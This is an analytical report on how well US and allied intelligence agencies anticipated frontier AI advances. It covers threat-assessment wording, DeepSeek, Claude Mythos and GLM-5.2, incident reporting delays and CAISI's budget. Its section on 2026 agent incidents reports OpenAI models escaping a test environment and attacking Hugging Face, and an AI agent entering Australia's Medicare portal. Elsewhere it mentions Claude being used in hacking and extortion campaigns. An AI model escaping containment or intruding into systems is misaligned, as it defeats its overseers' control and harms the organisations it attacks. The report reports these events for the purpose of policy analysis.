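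Tulsi Gabbard, then the intelligence director, went slightly further in her prepared remarks to the Senate, which ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) reproduces. She raised the possibility of a Chinese lead without giving it a probability, using the words "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S." before warning about the risks of using AI widely.

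In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, given the next day, Gabbard (2026) left out the clause and introduced the claim about China with "The IC assesses" (IC means the intelligence community). She added these words to many other claims in the same speech, so they are not evidence of greater certainty about AI. She told the House committee that she was presenting the agencies' assessments, not her own opinions.

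### What the assessments never mention

The China chapters of the first three editions and the whole of the fourth do not name any Chinese AI developer, compare any Chinese model with an American one, or estimate a lag in months. They also give no figure for China's computing power and do not discuss how much AI research its companies have automated.

The China chapter of the 2025 edition mentions only "a large number of PRC-developed models", although the edition used information available up to 18 March, eight weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused Chinese developers of distillation weeks before the 2026 edition came out, but that edition mentions neither the accusations nor the practice.

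Secrecy can't fully explain this, because the agencies publish specific judgements on subjects at least as sensitive. The 2026 edition projects that the number of foreign missiles able to threaten the United States will rise from over 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035. It estimates that ISIS has 12,000 to 18,000 members. It says that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027.

Missiles are easier to count than AI progress is to measure, and the agencies have decades of practice counting them. But some official evidence on AI was already public. CAISI had published test scores for DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models in 2025, and the agencies could have cited them without exposing a source. They may have thought benchmark scores did not belong in a short report on threats, or they may have disagreed about what the scores meant.

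### What public analysts were saying

Outside researchers published more specific assessments at about the same times. In April 2023, a month after the agencies published their single line, Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao surveyed 26 large Chinese models in a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation.

Stanford University's 2025 AI Index used a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. On that measure, the best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70% in February 2025, around when the agencies were finishing their 2024 and 2025 editions. In May 2026, two months after the latest edition, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four months, and CAISI estimated that DeepSeek lagged by eight.

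The public estimates also have weaknesses. Voters may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one, and models that receive similar votes may differ widely in hacking ability. But unlike the official assessments, they come with an explanation of their methods, so a reader can work out why the estimates differ.

Officials' speeches have added little information about foreign AI progress. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported in April that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, considered AI vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China. He was discussing the CIA's own use of AI, including "AI co-workers" for its analysts within two years, so his remark isn't evidence of whether Chinese developers were catching up.

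### Older American forecasts

The agencies' most easily checked technology forecast was about chip factories. In the 2024 edition, they predicted that China would produce 40% of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type used in cars and appliances, by 2025. A year later they put China's share at 39.3%, which was close, although this figure measured factory capacity and also included even older chips. They based the forecast on the number of new factories due to open. Analysts can count those years in advance, but they have no comparably visible sign that a new training method is coming.

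The 2024 and 2025 editions also said China would "face challenges" making advanced 7-nanometre chips in high volume and quality without better equipment. This prediction matters more for AI, but its accuracy is harder to judge because neither edition said how many chips would count as high volume or what share could be defective.

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change. Congress created the commission, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. It was not an intelligence agency, though its vice-chair was a former deputy defence secretary. Halfway through that decade, Chinese developers still trail American ones, by perhaps six to nine months on private tests.

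That does not prove the commission wrong, since its deadline is 2031 and the trends did change when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The condition made sense in a report meant to persuade Congress to act, but almost no outcome could now count against the forecast, because the commission can claim success if China leads in 2031 and credit the restrictions if it doesn't.

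*Global Trends 2040*, which the National Intelligence Council published a month later, is even harder to judge for accuracy. It forecast that AI would benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, a claim so broad that almost any outcome would fit it. It also described five possible worlds without saying how likely each was. In one, the United States and other democracies lead in technology. In another, China is the leading state but does not dominate the world. Such scenarios can help officials prepare for several futures, but they cannot be counted as forecasts of whichever one happens.

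### British forecasts about AI and hacking

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, has made forecasts that are much easier to grade because they include dates and probability words. Its assessments, published in January 2024 and May 2025, cover how attackers will use AI but do not rank countries' AI developers.

| NCSC forecast | Made | Probability word | Result by late 2026 |
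|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years | January 2024 | Almost certain | Serious attacks rose, but AI's part in this is unclear |
| More advanced uses of AI in hacking will appear before 2025 | January 2024 | Unlikely | The best-known public case came in September 2025 |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will appear before 2027 | May 2025 | Unlikely | Depends on the definition |

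The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The first forecast was right about the direction, but attacks might have risen without AI. To judge the forecast properly, the NCSC would have to know how many attackers used AI and what they could have done without it.

The NCSC's third forecast, that a fully automated attack was unlikely, came close to failing within months, when Claude carried out most of the GTG-1002 hacking campaign. People still made the important decisions, so the attack was not fully automated. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model hacked into other companies' systems. This looks more like the event the NCSC thought unlikely, but the forecast was about human attackers using AI, not a developer losing control of a model.

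A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If "unlikely" means 30%, the NCSC would score 0.09 on its third forecast if no fully automated attack occurred, and 0.49 if one did. The grade therefore depends almost entirely on whether the OpenAI incident counts.

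A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because unlikely events sometimes happen. If an agency's "almost certain" forecasts came true only 80% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting 13 in a row right. Outsiders would therefore need to see about 13 correct forecasts in a row to rule out such a poor record. In four years, the China chapters of the US assessments have used "almost certainly" about Chinese AI once.

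### Criticism of the 2026 edition

The main complaint about the edition's treatment of AI was about propaganda. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that neither the text nor the Senate hearing meaningfully discussed AI's role in disinformation, election interference or the spread of autocracy, topics that officials had discussed at length in 2024. The 2024 edition warned that China was using generative AI in its influence operations, according to GovConExec.

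Defense One linked the change to the Trump administration's dismantling of government work against disinformation. That is plausible, since Gabbard said the assessment followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy. The change does not show that analysts had stopped collecting on the subject, because an agency can keep studying a threat its leaders prefer not to discuss in public.

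The National Interest (2026) praised the 2026 edition's analysis of cyber threats but criticised it for hedging on specific ongoing operations. The 2026 edition does not name Volt Typhoon or Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American infrastructure and telephone networks that the 2025 edition had named. It also omits GTG-1002, although Anthropic had described that campaign four months earlier and attributed it to the Chinese state.

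The agencies may have doubted Anthropic's attribution or decided that a report covering the whole world had no room for the case. They may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, which the 2026 text describes as seeking a stable economic relationship with Washington. The two presidents had reached a trade agreement the previous October.

Gabbard gave the Senate one example of AI in a cyberattack, from August 2025, when "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort hospitals, emergency services, governments and religious institutions. Defense One called the operation "China-run", but that description is not in her prepared text. The victims match those in a case Anthropic published that month, in which a criminal used Claude against at least 17 organisations. If it is the same case, her only concrete example came from Anthropic's public report.

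### Why the public version may be vague

Agencies have good reasons to publish less than they know. If an assessment gave the test score of a model that DeepSeek had not released, DeepSeek would know that someone had leaked it or that an intruder had read its files. Even a rough estimate of how many months behind a foreign developer was could be risky if it differed sharply from public estimates, because readers would ask what evidence the agencies had.

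The assessment also leaves out detail for reasons unrelated to protecting sources. Many agencies must accept its wording, and they can agree on a vague sentence more easily than on a number. It also concentrates on threats in the coming year, so analysts may save a longer-term forecast of Chinese progress for another document. Every edition offers policymakers more detail "in a classified setting".

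That offer does not show that the classified version is better. An agency with an excellent source inside Moonshot might publish the phrase "most capable competitor", and so might an agency whose analysts had only read the news. The agencies are unusually precise about chip factories and missiles, which makes the second possibility harder to dismiss but does not prove it.

ODNI could publish some forecasts that outsiders can later check, without exposing anyone. For example, it could give the probability that, within a year, CAISI will rate a released Chinese model less than four months behind the best American one. Analysts could use secret intelligence to estimate the probability, and CAISI's published tests would later show whether it happened. After several years, outsiders could compare the agencies' accuracy with that of public forecasters who had answered the same questions.

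## Did governments know about major advances before the public?

The developer of at least one major American model told the US government about it before release. There is no public evidence that the government had similar warning of an important Chinese model. In 2026, governments seem to have learned late about AI agents that had broken into computer systems, in one case twelve weeks late.

A government can know more than the public in several ways. It may hold unpublished facts, such as an unreleased model's test scores. It may learn of an advance earlier, even if the same facts become public a week later. Or it may interpret public facts better, for instance by recognising from a research paper that a little-known company is about to catch up with OpenAI. An agency can do one of these without the others, so it might misunderstand a secret test score while a White House adviser draws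 the right conclusion from a public paper.

The table lists the main cases. Much of the evidence is what officials and companies have said about themselves.

| Event | Date | Earliest public evidence that officials knew | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Released 30 November 2022 | None about the product; from 2021 a few White House staff expected rapid progress in AI | Participants' memories, supported by an article from 2020 |
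| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | Released 26 December 2024 and 20 January 2025 | White House staff followed the company from about November 2023, after an earlier public release | One former adviser's memory; other officials professed surprise |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April 2026 | Anthropic briefed senior officials before any outside release | The company's own statement, which fits later reports of government use |
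| GLM-5.2 | Drew wide attention on 20–21 June 2026 | None from before the release | Officials later said China had moved faster than agencies expected |
| AI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | Entered 18 June 2026 | The government received a report on 10 September | Reported dates only |

### ChatGPT

No official is known to have expected ChatGPT itself, but some who joined the White House in 2021 already believed AI would advance quickly. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, explained why in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. In 2020 Dario Amodei and colleagues, who later founded Anthropic, published a paper on scaling laws, which describe mathematically how models improve with more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3 then provided further evidence that large investments in computing produced better models. That summer Buchanan argued in *Foreign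 Affairs* that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power.

Buchanan and a few like-minded colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 getting export controls on advanced chips approved. The government announced them in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Buchanan's group had judged public evidence well, without needing private facts about OpenAI's plans. His article, published two years before ChatGPT, shows that this is not just hindsight.

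The export controls are weaker evidence of foresight than their timing suggests. Buchanan says officials justified them by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking. He also says the policy made sense whether or not AI became very powerful, so an official could have supported it without expecting anything like ChatGPT. Buchanan recalls that few people cared about AI at the time, when the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

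In 2022 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, brought several agencies together for a planning exercise on an AI race with China, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. The exercise shows that officials were thinking about what powerful AI would mean, but not that they had secret information about how close it was.

It's hard to say what a useful warning about ChatGPT would have contained. The model behind it was only a modest improvement on ones that programmers could already use. The surprise was how many people wanted to talk to it, which a spy would not have learned from OpenAI's files.

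Congress was slower to learn about AI. Senators received their first classified briefing on the subject in July 2023, as Elkind reported in *Senators leave classified AI briefing confident but wary of ‘existential’ threat*. ChatGPT had been out for more than seven months by then, and tens of millions of people had used it. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, called the briefing "eye-opening".

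### What officials knew about DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the most disputed case, because some officials say they were watching the company and others say it surprised them. On 28 January 2025, eight days after DeepSeek released R1, the White House press secretary said the National Security Council was "looking into" its security implications, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). An opinion article in The Cipher Brief said senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

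Buchanan gave a different account that March in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He said the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023, when the company released its first coding model, and had seen its systems improve throughout 2024. He thought V3 should have received the attention that R1 did, because it showed how efficiently DeepSeek could train a model. He did not find it unusual that R1 added reasoning to V3.

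"We read their papers," Buchanan said of DeepSeek's engineers. He also mentioned the chief executive's comment that a shortage of advanced chips was holding the company back more than a lack of money or talent. Both sources were public, though Buchanan may also have seen secret reports that he could not discuss.

He also had a reason to play down the surprise. He had helped write the export controls, and critics were citing DeepSeek as proof that they had failed. The policy would look sounder if the White House had expected DeepSeek's progress. His account is still plausible, since the research firm SemiAnalysis had also published several articles about DeepSeek before R1, according to The Cipher Brief.

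Officials had received one private estimate that proved about right. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, said at a conference that the company spoke to the National Security Council and the Energy Department before releasing its first reasoning model and told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, The Washington Times (2025) reported. OpenAI released that model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later.

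OpenAI had therefore estimated its lead fairly accurately, but Mulligan said it had expected an American company to catch up first. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024, so anyone who tried it had two months' notice that a Chinese company was close. Officials who remembered OpenAI's estimate and had seen the preview could have predicted roughly what happened in January.

Reports about the Pentagon have caused further confusion. The Cipher Brief's article cites claims that Pentagon employees used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, and infers that some national security staff knew what it could do. But *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried in The Star, cites one unnamed person as saying that military personnel began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code that autumn. It reports that staff used the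 new chatbot for at least two days in late January before the Pentagon moved to block it.

That person added that the earlier downloads had not worried the Pentagon's security teams because the teams did not realise the code was Chinese. If so, the department seems to have known less than an attentive member of the public, who could have looked the company up. A programmer who downloads free code may also not know how good the developer's next model will be.

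Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, is probably the best witness to the agencies' surprise at DeepSeek, because he can see classified assessments. In late January he was still asking, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025) reported that he later said DeepSeek had caught the intelligence community "off guard". He may not have seen every relevant report, and it is unclear from his comment whether the agencies missed the company, its abilities or the stock market's reaction.

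Chip Usher, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, also guessed that the agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough. But he said in The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security* that he had not seen current intelligence and was judging from the public reactions of markets and policymakers. His guess is therefore not independent evidence.

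The surprise over DeepSeek looks mainly like a failure of judgement. Fist told a House committee in April 2025 that DeepSeek's research was public and that people knew it relied on American chips, yet Washington did not anticipate its impact. He argued that the government's first response relied on DeepSeek's own account of its abilities because officials had no independent analysis. CAISI did not publish one until September. Someone who could run V3 the week it came out and explain the results to the president's staff might have helped more than additional secret intelligence.

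### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest case of officials learning about a major advance before the public. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it had briefed senior officials across the US government on the model's full capabilities before any outside release, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. Officials also held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies before the rollout.

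Anthropic's statement is credible, since the officials it briefed could easily have contradicted it. The statement gives no dates for the briefings, so officials may have known anywhere from a few days to several months before the public. They also learned only what Anthropic chose to tell them. Until someone in government ran the model, they could not check whether the company had exaggerated the model's abilities or missed some.

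Axios reported in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos by 19 April despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. CAISI was reportedly testing the model. Both agencies could therefore evaluate it themselves, while most outside researchers had to rely on Anthropic's reports.

Other parts of government had to wait for access. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the model to more than 40 companies and organisations, but not to CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency. An Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities. CISA thus had early information but could not run the model on its own systems, while some private companies already could.

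In June, Defense One (2026) said federal agencies would soon get access to Mythos. It also said technology leaders in several departments had complained privately that the White House's cyber office had not told them enough about using the model to look for flaws. A bank on Anthropic's list may therefore have known more about what Mythos could do for its security than some federal departments did.

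California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, seems not to have known about Claude Mythos before the public did. Its bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), came out on 28 April, three weeks after the announcement. It gave the release date as 14 April, a week later than the actual date, and relied on what "Anthropic indicates" about the model.

Congressional overseers were also asking basic questions months later. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators asked how the administration was evaluating frontier models, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Warner may have known part of the answer and wanted the administration to give it in public. But if even he did not know, the government's early knowledge was limited to a small part of the executive branch.

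Executive Order 14409 could increase that advantage by giving the NSA early access to more models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball, a former White House adviser, worries that agencies could one day test models the public doesn't know about against secret standards. He thinks a society adapts better to new technology when many people can work on the problems at once. A government that learns of an advance first could use the time to repair its own systems, but it would lose the help of people who don't know they need to prepare.

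### GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 shows how little the public can tell about whether governments had advance warning of Chinese models. Zhipu's model drew wide attention on the weekend of 20–21 June 2026 because it seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at long tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. No official has publicly claimed to have expected it, and officials' later comments to Axios about the speed of Chinese progress suggest they did not.

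The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued their joint warning about AI on Monday 22 June, but the timing was probably a coincidence. Six agencies in five countries would have struggled to write and approve it over the preceding weekend, and they had probably been preparing it for some time with models such as Mythos in mind.

Officials may also have expected the model without knowing its name or release date. That month David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. In July, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and placed it six months behind, at the low end of his range. But public estimates were in the same range or lower, so Sacks's figure isn't evidence that he had better information than anyone else.

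An analyst could have roughly predicted GLM-5.2's arrival without any secret information. In February, she could have taken the best American models from the previous December, assumed that China would match them after six to eight months, and forecast an equivalent Chinese model between June and August. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so her forecast would have been right. Intelligence could have added which company would get there first, in which week, and whether it had something better that it did not plan to release.

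### Late reports of the 2026 agent incidents

Some of the most important events of 2026 were accidents involving AI agents, which governments learned about from others. On 18 June an AI agent reportedly entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was reportedly told on 10 September, 84 days later. For comparison, California's deadline for reporting serious incidents is 15 days.

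The government ran the portal, so its records may have contained traces of the visit, but such records typically show network addresses and times. Staff may have had no way to tell that the visitor was an AI agent or who was responsible for it. This differs from missing DeepSeek's progress, because officials could have had excellent intelligence on every frontier developer's newest model and still not have known that one of those models had been inside their system.

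Because of the delay, Australian officials lost almost three months in which they could have checked what the agent had seen and warned other departments. The public may have heard even later, so the delay doesn't show that the government knew less than the public.

Developers can be slow to find out too. OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped a test environment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

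So for four days, anyone could read about the attack, but OpenAI had not yet traced it to its own agents. A government that relied on OpenAI for information would have had to wait at least that long to learn the source. An agency watching the attackers' internet traffic might have found it sooner, but it would have needed to know where to look, and American law would have restricted how it investigated an American company.

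Reporting can work better when a company discovers the problem itself. Anthropic told the authorities about the hacking group GTG-1002 before publishing its account in November 2025, so officials probably had several weeks' notice. Reporting seems to have worked better in this case because Anthropic was watching its own customers, whereas OpenAI first had to realise that an attack on another company had come from its own test.

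### What silence about Chinese AI could mean

The lack of public evidence about Chinese developers could mean that the agencies have good intelligence and are keeping it secret, or that they mostly read the same papers and news reports as everyone else.

The first explanation has some support. Agencies with a source inside DeepSeek would have to hide it. Buchanan says that several intelligence leaders understood AI, including David Cohen at the CIA and Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence. The CIA also claims to have doubled its reporting on foreign technology, but none of this shows what the reports contained.

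The Pentagon began blocking the R1 chatbot eight days after its release, and the White House was still looking into R1's implications. If the agencies had had good warning, one might expect officials to have told the Pentagon's network managers to block the chatbot before staff used it, or to have prepared an assessment that the White House could use on the day of release.

This is weak evidence against the first explanation. A report from a sensitive source might have reached only a few dozen people, none of whom managed Pentagon computers. The administration also changed on the day DeepSeek released R1, so an accurate warning written in December could have gone to officials who had left by the time it mattered.

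On 18 January 2025, two days before DeepSeek released R1, Axios published an interview in which Sullivan, then in his last days in office, warned about an AI race with China. The article does not mention DeepSeek, but this is weak evidence of what he knew. He may have avoided the subject because he knew secrets about it, or Axios may have left his comments out. He said that private companies were developing AI outside government and the system of security clearances.

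Buchanan gave a related reason for the government's weak starting position. The Pentagon paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, satellites and the internet, so officials understood those technologies as they developed, but private companies funded frontier AI. He said developers told the White House in general terms that powerful systems were coming sooner than officials thought and that the government should get ready.

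This would have given officials an early sense of what the companies expected. But companies that need investment, electricity and favourable rules benefit when officials believe their products will soon be very powerful. The message proved broadly right, but officials who heard it in 2023 could not easily tell whether it was a sound forecast or a sales pitch.

There is also direct evidence that officials use public research. Fortune (2023) reported that lawmakers and intelligence officials widely read reports by outside groups that draw on satellite images and online posts, such as the Institute for the Study of War's daily analyses of the fighting in Ukraine. Agencies may rely on outside research more or less for AI than they do for war.

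Statements after closed briefings have not revealed much more. In July 2025 Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said after one that frontier developers "may soon achieve self-improving AI" and called for strict export controls (House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford* (2025)). Developers were already making similar predictions in public. He may have heard better evidence in the briefing, but he could have based the quoted remarks on public information alone.

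The second explanation is clearly wrong for American models, because the NSA and CAISI have used models that the public could not. It fits the evidence on Chinese models somewhat better. Everything Buchanan described was public, and Warner, who could see secret reports, was unsure how good DeepSeek was. The agencies might still have held secret facts about DeepSeek that nobody recognised as important. Outsiders could not distinguish that from having no secret facts, and collecting more facts would not help the agencies recognise which ones mattered.

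Officials' understanding could also have changed since then. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the intelligence agencies' understanding of AI was "nascent" but improved during his four years in the White House. He feared it was getting worse as skilled people left. He has never worked in an intelligence agency and now advises Anthropic and other companies, so he may not know how well the agencies have done since 2025.

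### Why failures are easier to see than successes

The public hears about intelligence failures more often than successes. When a model surprises the government, shares fall, senators complain and officials give interviews. An agency's correct prediction usually stays secret to protect its source. Governments sometimes publicize a success, as the United States did when it warned in late 2021 and early 2022 that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, but the United States has published no such warning about a particular Chinese model.

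A rough calculation shows how misleading this can be. Let *h* be the share of foreign advances that an agency correctly predicts, *a* the chance that the public learns of a correct prediction, and *b* the chance that it learns of a failure. Among the cases that the public hears about, the share of correct predictions is

*ha* / (*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*)

If an agency predicted 75% of advances, and the public learned of 10% of its successes and 80% of its failures, only 27% of the publicly known cases would be successes. The agency would look bad at prediction even though it predicted most advances.

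If a bad agency predicted only 10% of advances, about 99% of its publicly known cases would be failures, compared with 73% for the good agency. DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 both appear to be failures. If they are the only two cases the public knows of, the chance that both would be failures is about 97% for the bad agency and 53% for the good one. Two failures are therefore less than twice as likely if the agency is bad, and someone who had thought the good and bad agencies equally likely should now put the chance of a bad one at about 65%.

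The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the invented disclosure rates are about right. If successes leaked as often as failures, the same two cases would be much stronger evidence of a bad agency. The calculation mainly shows that a few embarrassing surprises are not enough to judge how good the agencies are.

Other biases make governments look better informed than they are. Former officials can choose which of their predictions to mention in interviews, and few bring up the companies they watched that achieved little. Buchanan could cite an article from 2020, but he has published nothing comparable from 2023 or 2024 to show what he expected of DeepSeek. A dated memo, declassified later, would be much better evidence than an interview recorded after everyone knew the outcome.

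Some intelligence failures also stay hidden. If a Chinese developer uses a powerful model only internally and American agencies miss it, neither the agencies nor the public will know about the failure. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that because China uses models it has not released, the real gap between the two countries may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

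## Where governments lack technical expertise

An agency can steal an accurate document about a Chinese model and still misjudge the model. Engineers write training logs and memos for one another, so they leave out what the team already knows. A reader who has never trained a large model may not notice what is missing.

### Reading an intercepted memo

Suppose the NSA intercepts an internal memo about a Chinese developer's new model. In this invented case, it contains the following details:

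- The model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token.
- The team trained it on 20 trillion tokens, with 4,000 Nvidia H800 chips running for 16 days, at a cost of $3.1 million.
- The team restarted the run twice after "loss spikes".
- The model scored 81% on a programming test, "pass@4".

An analyst who knows China well but has never worked in AI might multiply 6 × 1 trillion parameters × 20 trillion tokens. She would report that the run took 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, which is above the threshold in Biden's old reporting order. An expert would count only the active parameters:

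6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁴

The true figure is a twenty-fifth of hers.

The expert would then check whether 4,000 chips could do that much work in 16 days. Each chip would have needed to perform about 8.7 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, or 87% of its usual maximum, and developers typically manage around 40%. Perhaps the team, like DeepSeek with V3, trained the model with 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's maximum speed. The memo might instead cover only the last part of the training or omit a second cluster, in which case the developer has more computing power than it appears to. Chinese counterintelligence may also have planted the memo and got the numbers wrong. The expert would ask collectors for the run's start date and number format, which the generalist would not know to do.

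She might also report that training "failed twice". Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and when it suddenly rises, engineers usually go back to a saved copy of the model and resume training. Two restarts may have delayed the team by only a day or two. She could also misread the $3.1 million as covering more than the final run.

"Pass@4" means that the model had four attempts at each task and passed if any of them worked. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded 34% of the time would score

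1 − 0.66⁴ ≈ 81%

A Chinese model that solves 81% of a test's tasks within four attempts could have a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 34% to 81%, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. A generalist who compared the 81% with an American model's 72% on one attempt could wrongly tell the White House that China had taken the lead.

If her summary left out "pass@4", an expert would need access to the raw reporting to catch the mistake. The Institute for Progress proposes giving experts that access.

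DeepSeek's V3 presented a similar problem in public. According to Fist (2025), the $5.6 million computing cost that DeepSeek claimed was about a tenth of the cost of equivalent American models developed eight months earlier. Fist pointed out that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold each year across the industry. Over eight months, that trend alone would cut the cost by a factor of 4^(8/12), or about 2.5. The remaining factor of four could reflect DeepSeek's own methods or errors in the estimates of American costs. A generalist unaware of this trend might conclude either that DeepSeek was lying or that American companies were wasting 90% of their money.

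### The team Fist wanted

Fist told Congress that the government needed a dedicated team to predict what unreleased models can do, based on their weights, code, research or indirect signs. The team would also interpret technical documents about foreign chips, combine secret intelligence with information from American developers, forecast dangers from hacking and biology, and help write the technical limits in export controls. He said this work required people who had worked on frontier-scale models.

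Fist also pointed out that the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45, whereas the median age was 25 on the Manhattan Project and 28 on the Apollo programme. Many of the people building today's best models are in their 20s, and almost none of them work for the government. But age is a poor measure of expertise. The federal figure covers every kind of scientist and engineer, and a 50-year-old who has run large training jobs would be more useful than a 25-year-old who has not. Fist's point about experience is stronger, though he did not say how many federal employees have that experience.

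### The 2020 review

The last broad public review of American intelligence on China, the House Intelligence Committee's *The China Deep Dive*, predates ChatGPT. Committee staff began the review in May 2019, and they interviewed intelligence officers for hundreds of hours, read thousands of assessments and visited facilities of over a dozen agencies and offices. *The China Deep Dive* concluded that the agencies had not adapted enough to China's rise, partly because they had treated other work as secondary to counterterrorism. It made 36 public recommendations and over 100 classified ones.

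Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman at the time, said in *Chairman Schiff Speech at the Brookings Institution* that the agencies obviously needed more Mandarin linguists and people with technical backgrounds. The review is good evidence of a shortage in 2020 because the staff could read classified material, but it was not about AI developers. The agencies have had six years since then to hire people, and no comparable public review shows whether they did.

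### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI is easier to assess because its budget is public. According to IFP, it had about $15 million in 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its annual allocation at $10 million, which does not include the loan.

The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. The budget follows almost exactly from the number of staff. IFP allows about $350,000 per person for salary and associated costs, then adds 10% for other overheads. It adds a further 10% of that total for contracts and 8% for computing:

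184 × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $84 million

By the same formula, $15 million would support about 33 people and $10 million about 22. These are rough estimates, since CAISI can borrow staff from other agencies and may pay them less. But they are consistent with Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. UK AISI lists over 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million.

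Others have proposed similar increases. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed an enlarged centre with its own high-security computing facilities.

| Budget or proposal | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | $15 million, including the loan |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House | $20 million |
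| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress | At least $84 million |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million |
| FAS | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| UK AISI | £66 million |

The president's request is close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal CAISI would need. A centre of that size could test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers, but would have little time to advise intelligence agencies on what to collect. Officials wrote the request before Mythos came out. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had already told Congress that CAISI could benefit from more resources, FedScoop (2026) reported in January.

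CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, in April but replaced him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Axios reported. The head of CAISI's parent institute has filled in since then. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They are some of the centre's most experienced people, and it would lose that experience unless it replaced them.

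### Pay, clearances and computing power

IFP's cost estimate uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP argues that CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than that, which special hiring rules allow. Frontier developers can offer several times as much, largely in shares.

Pay is only part of the explanation. UK AISI offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000, so even its best-paid specialists earn roughly the maximum on the ordinary American pay scale. It has still hired people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Early access to unreleased models, stable funding and influence over government policy probably helped. CAISI could offer the same access but could not promise stability in 2026.

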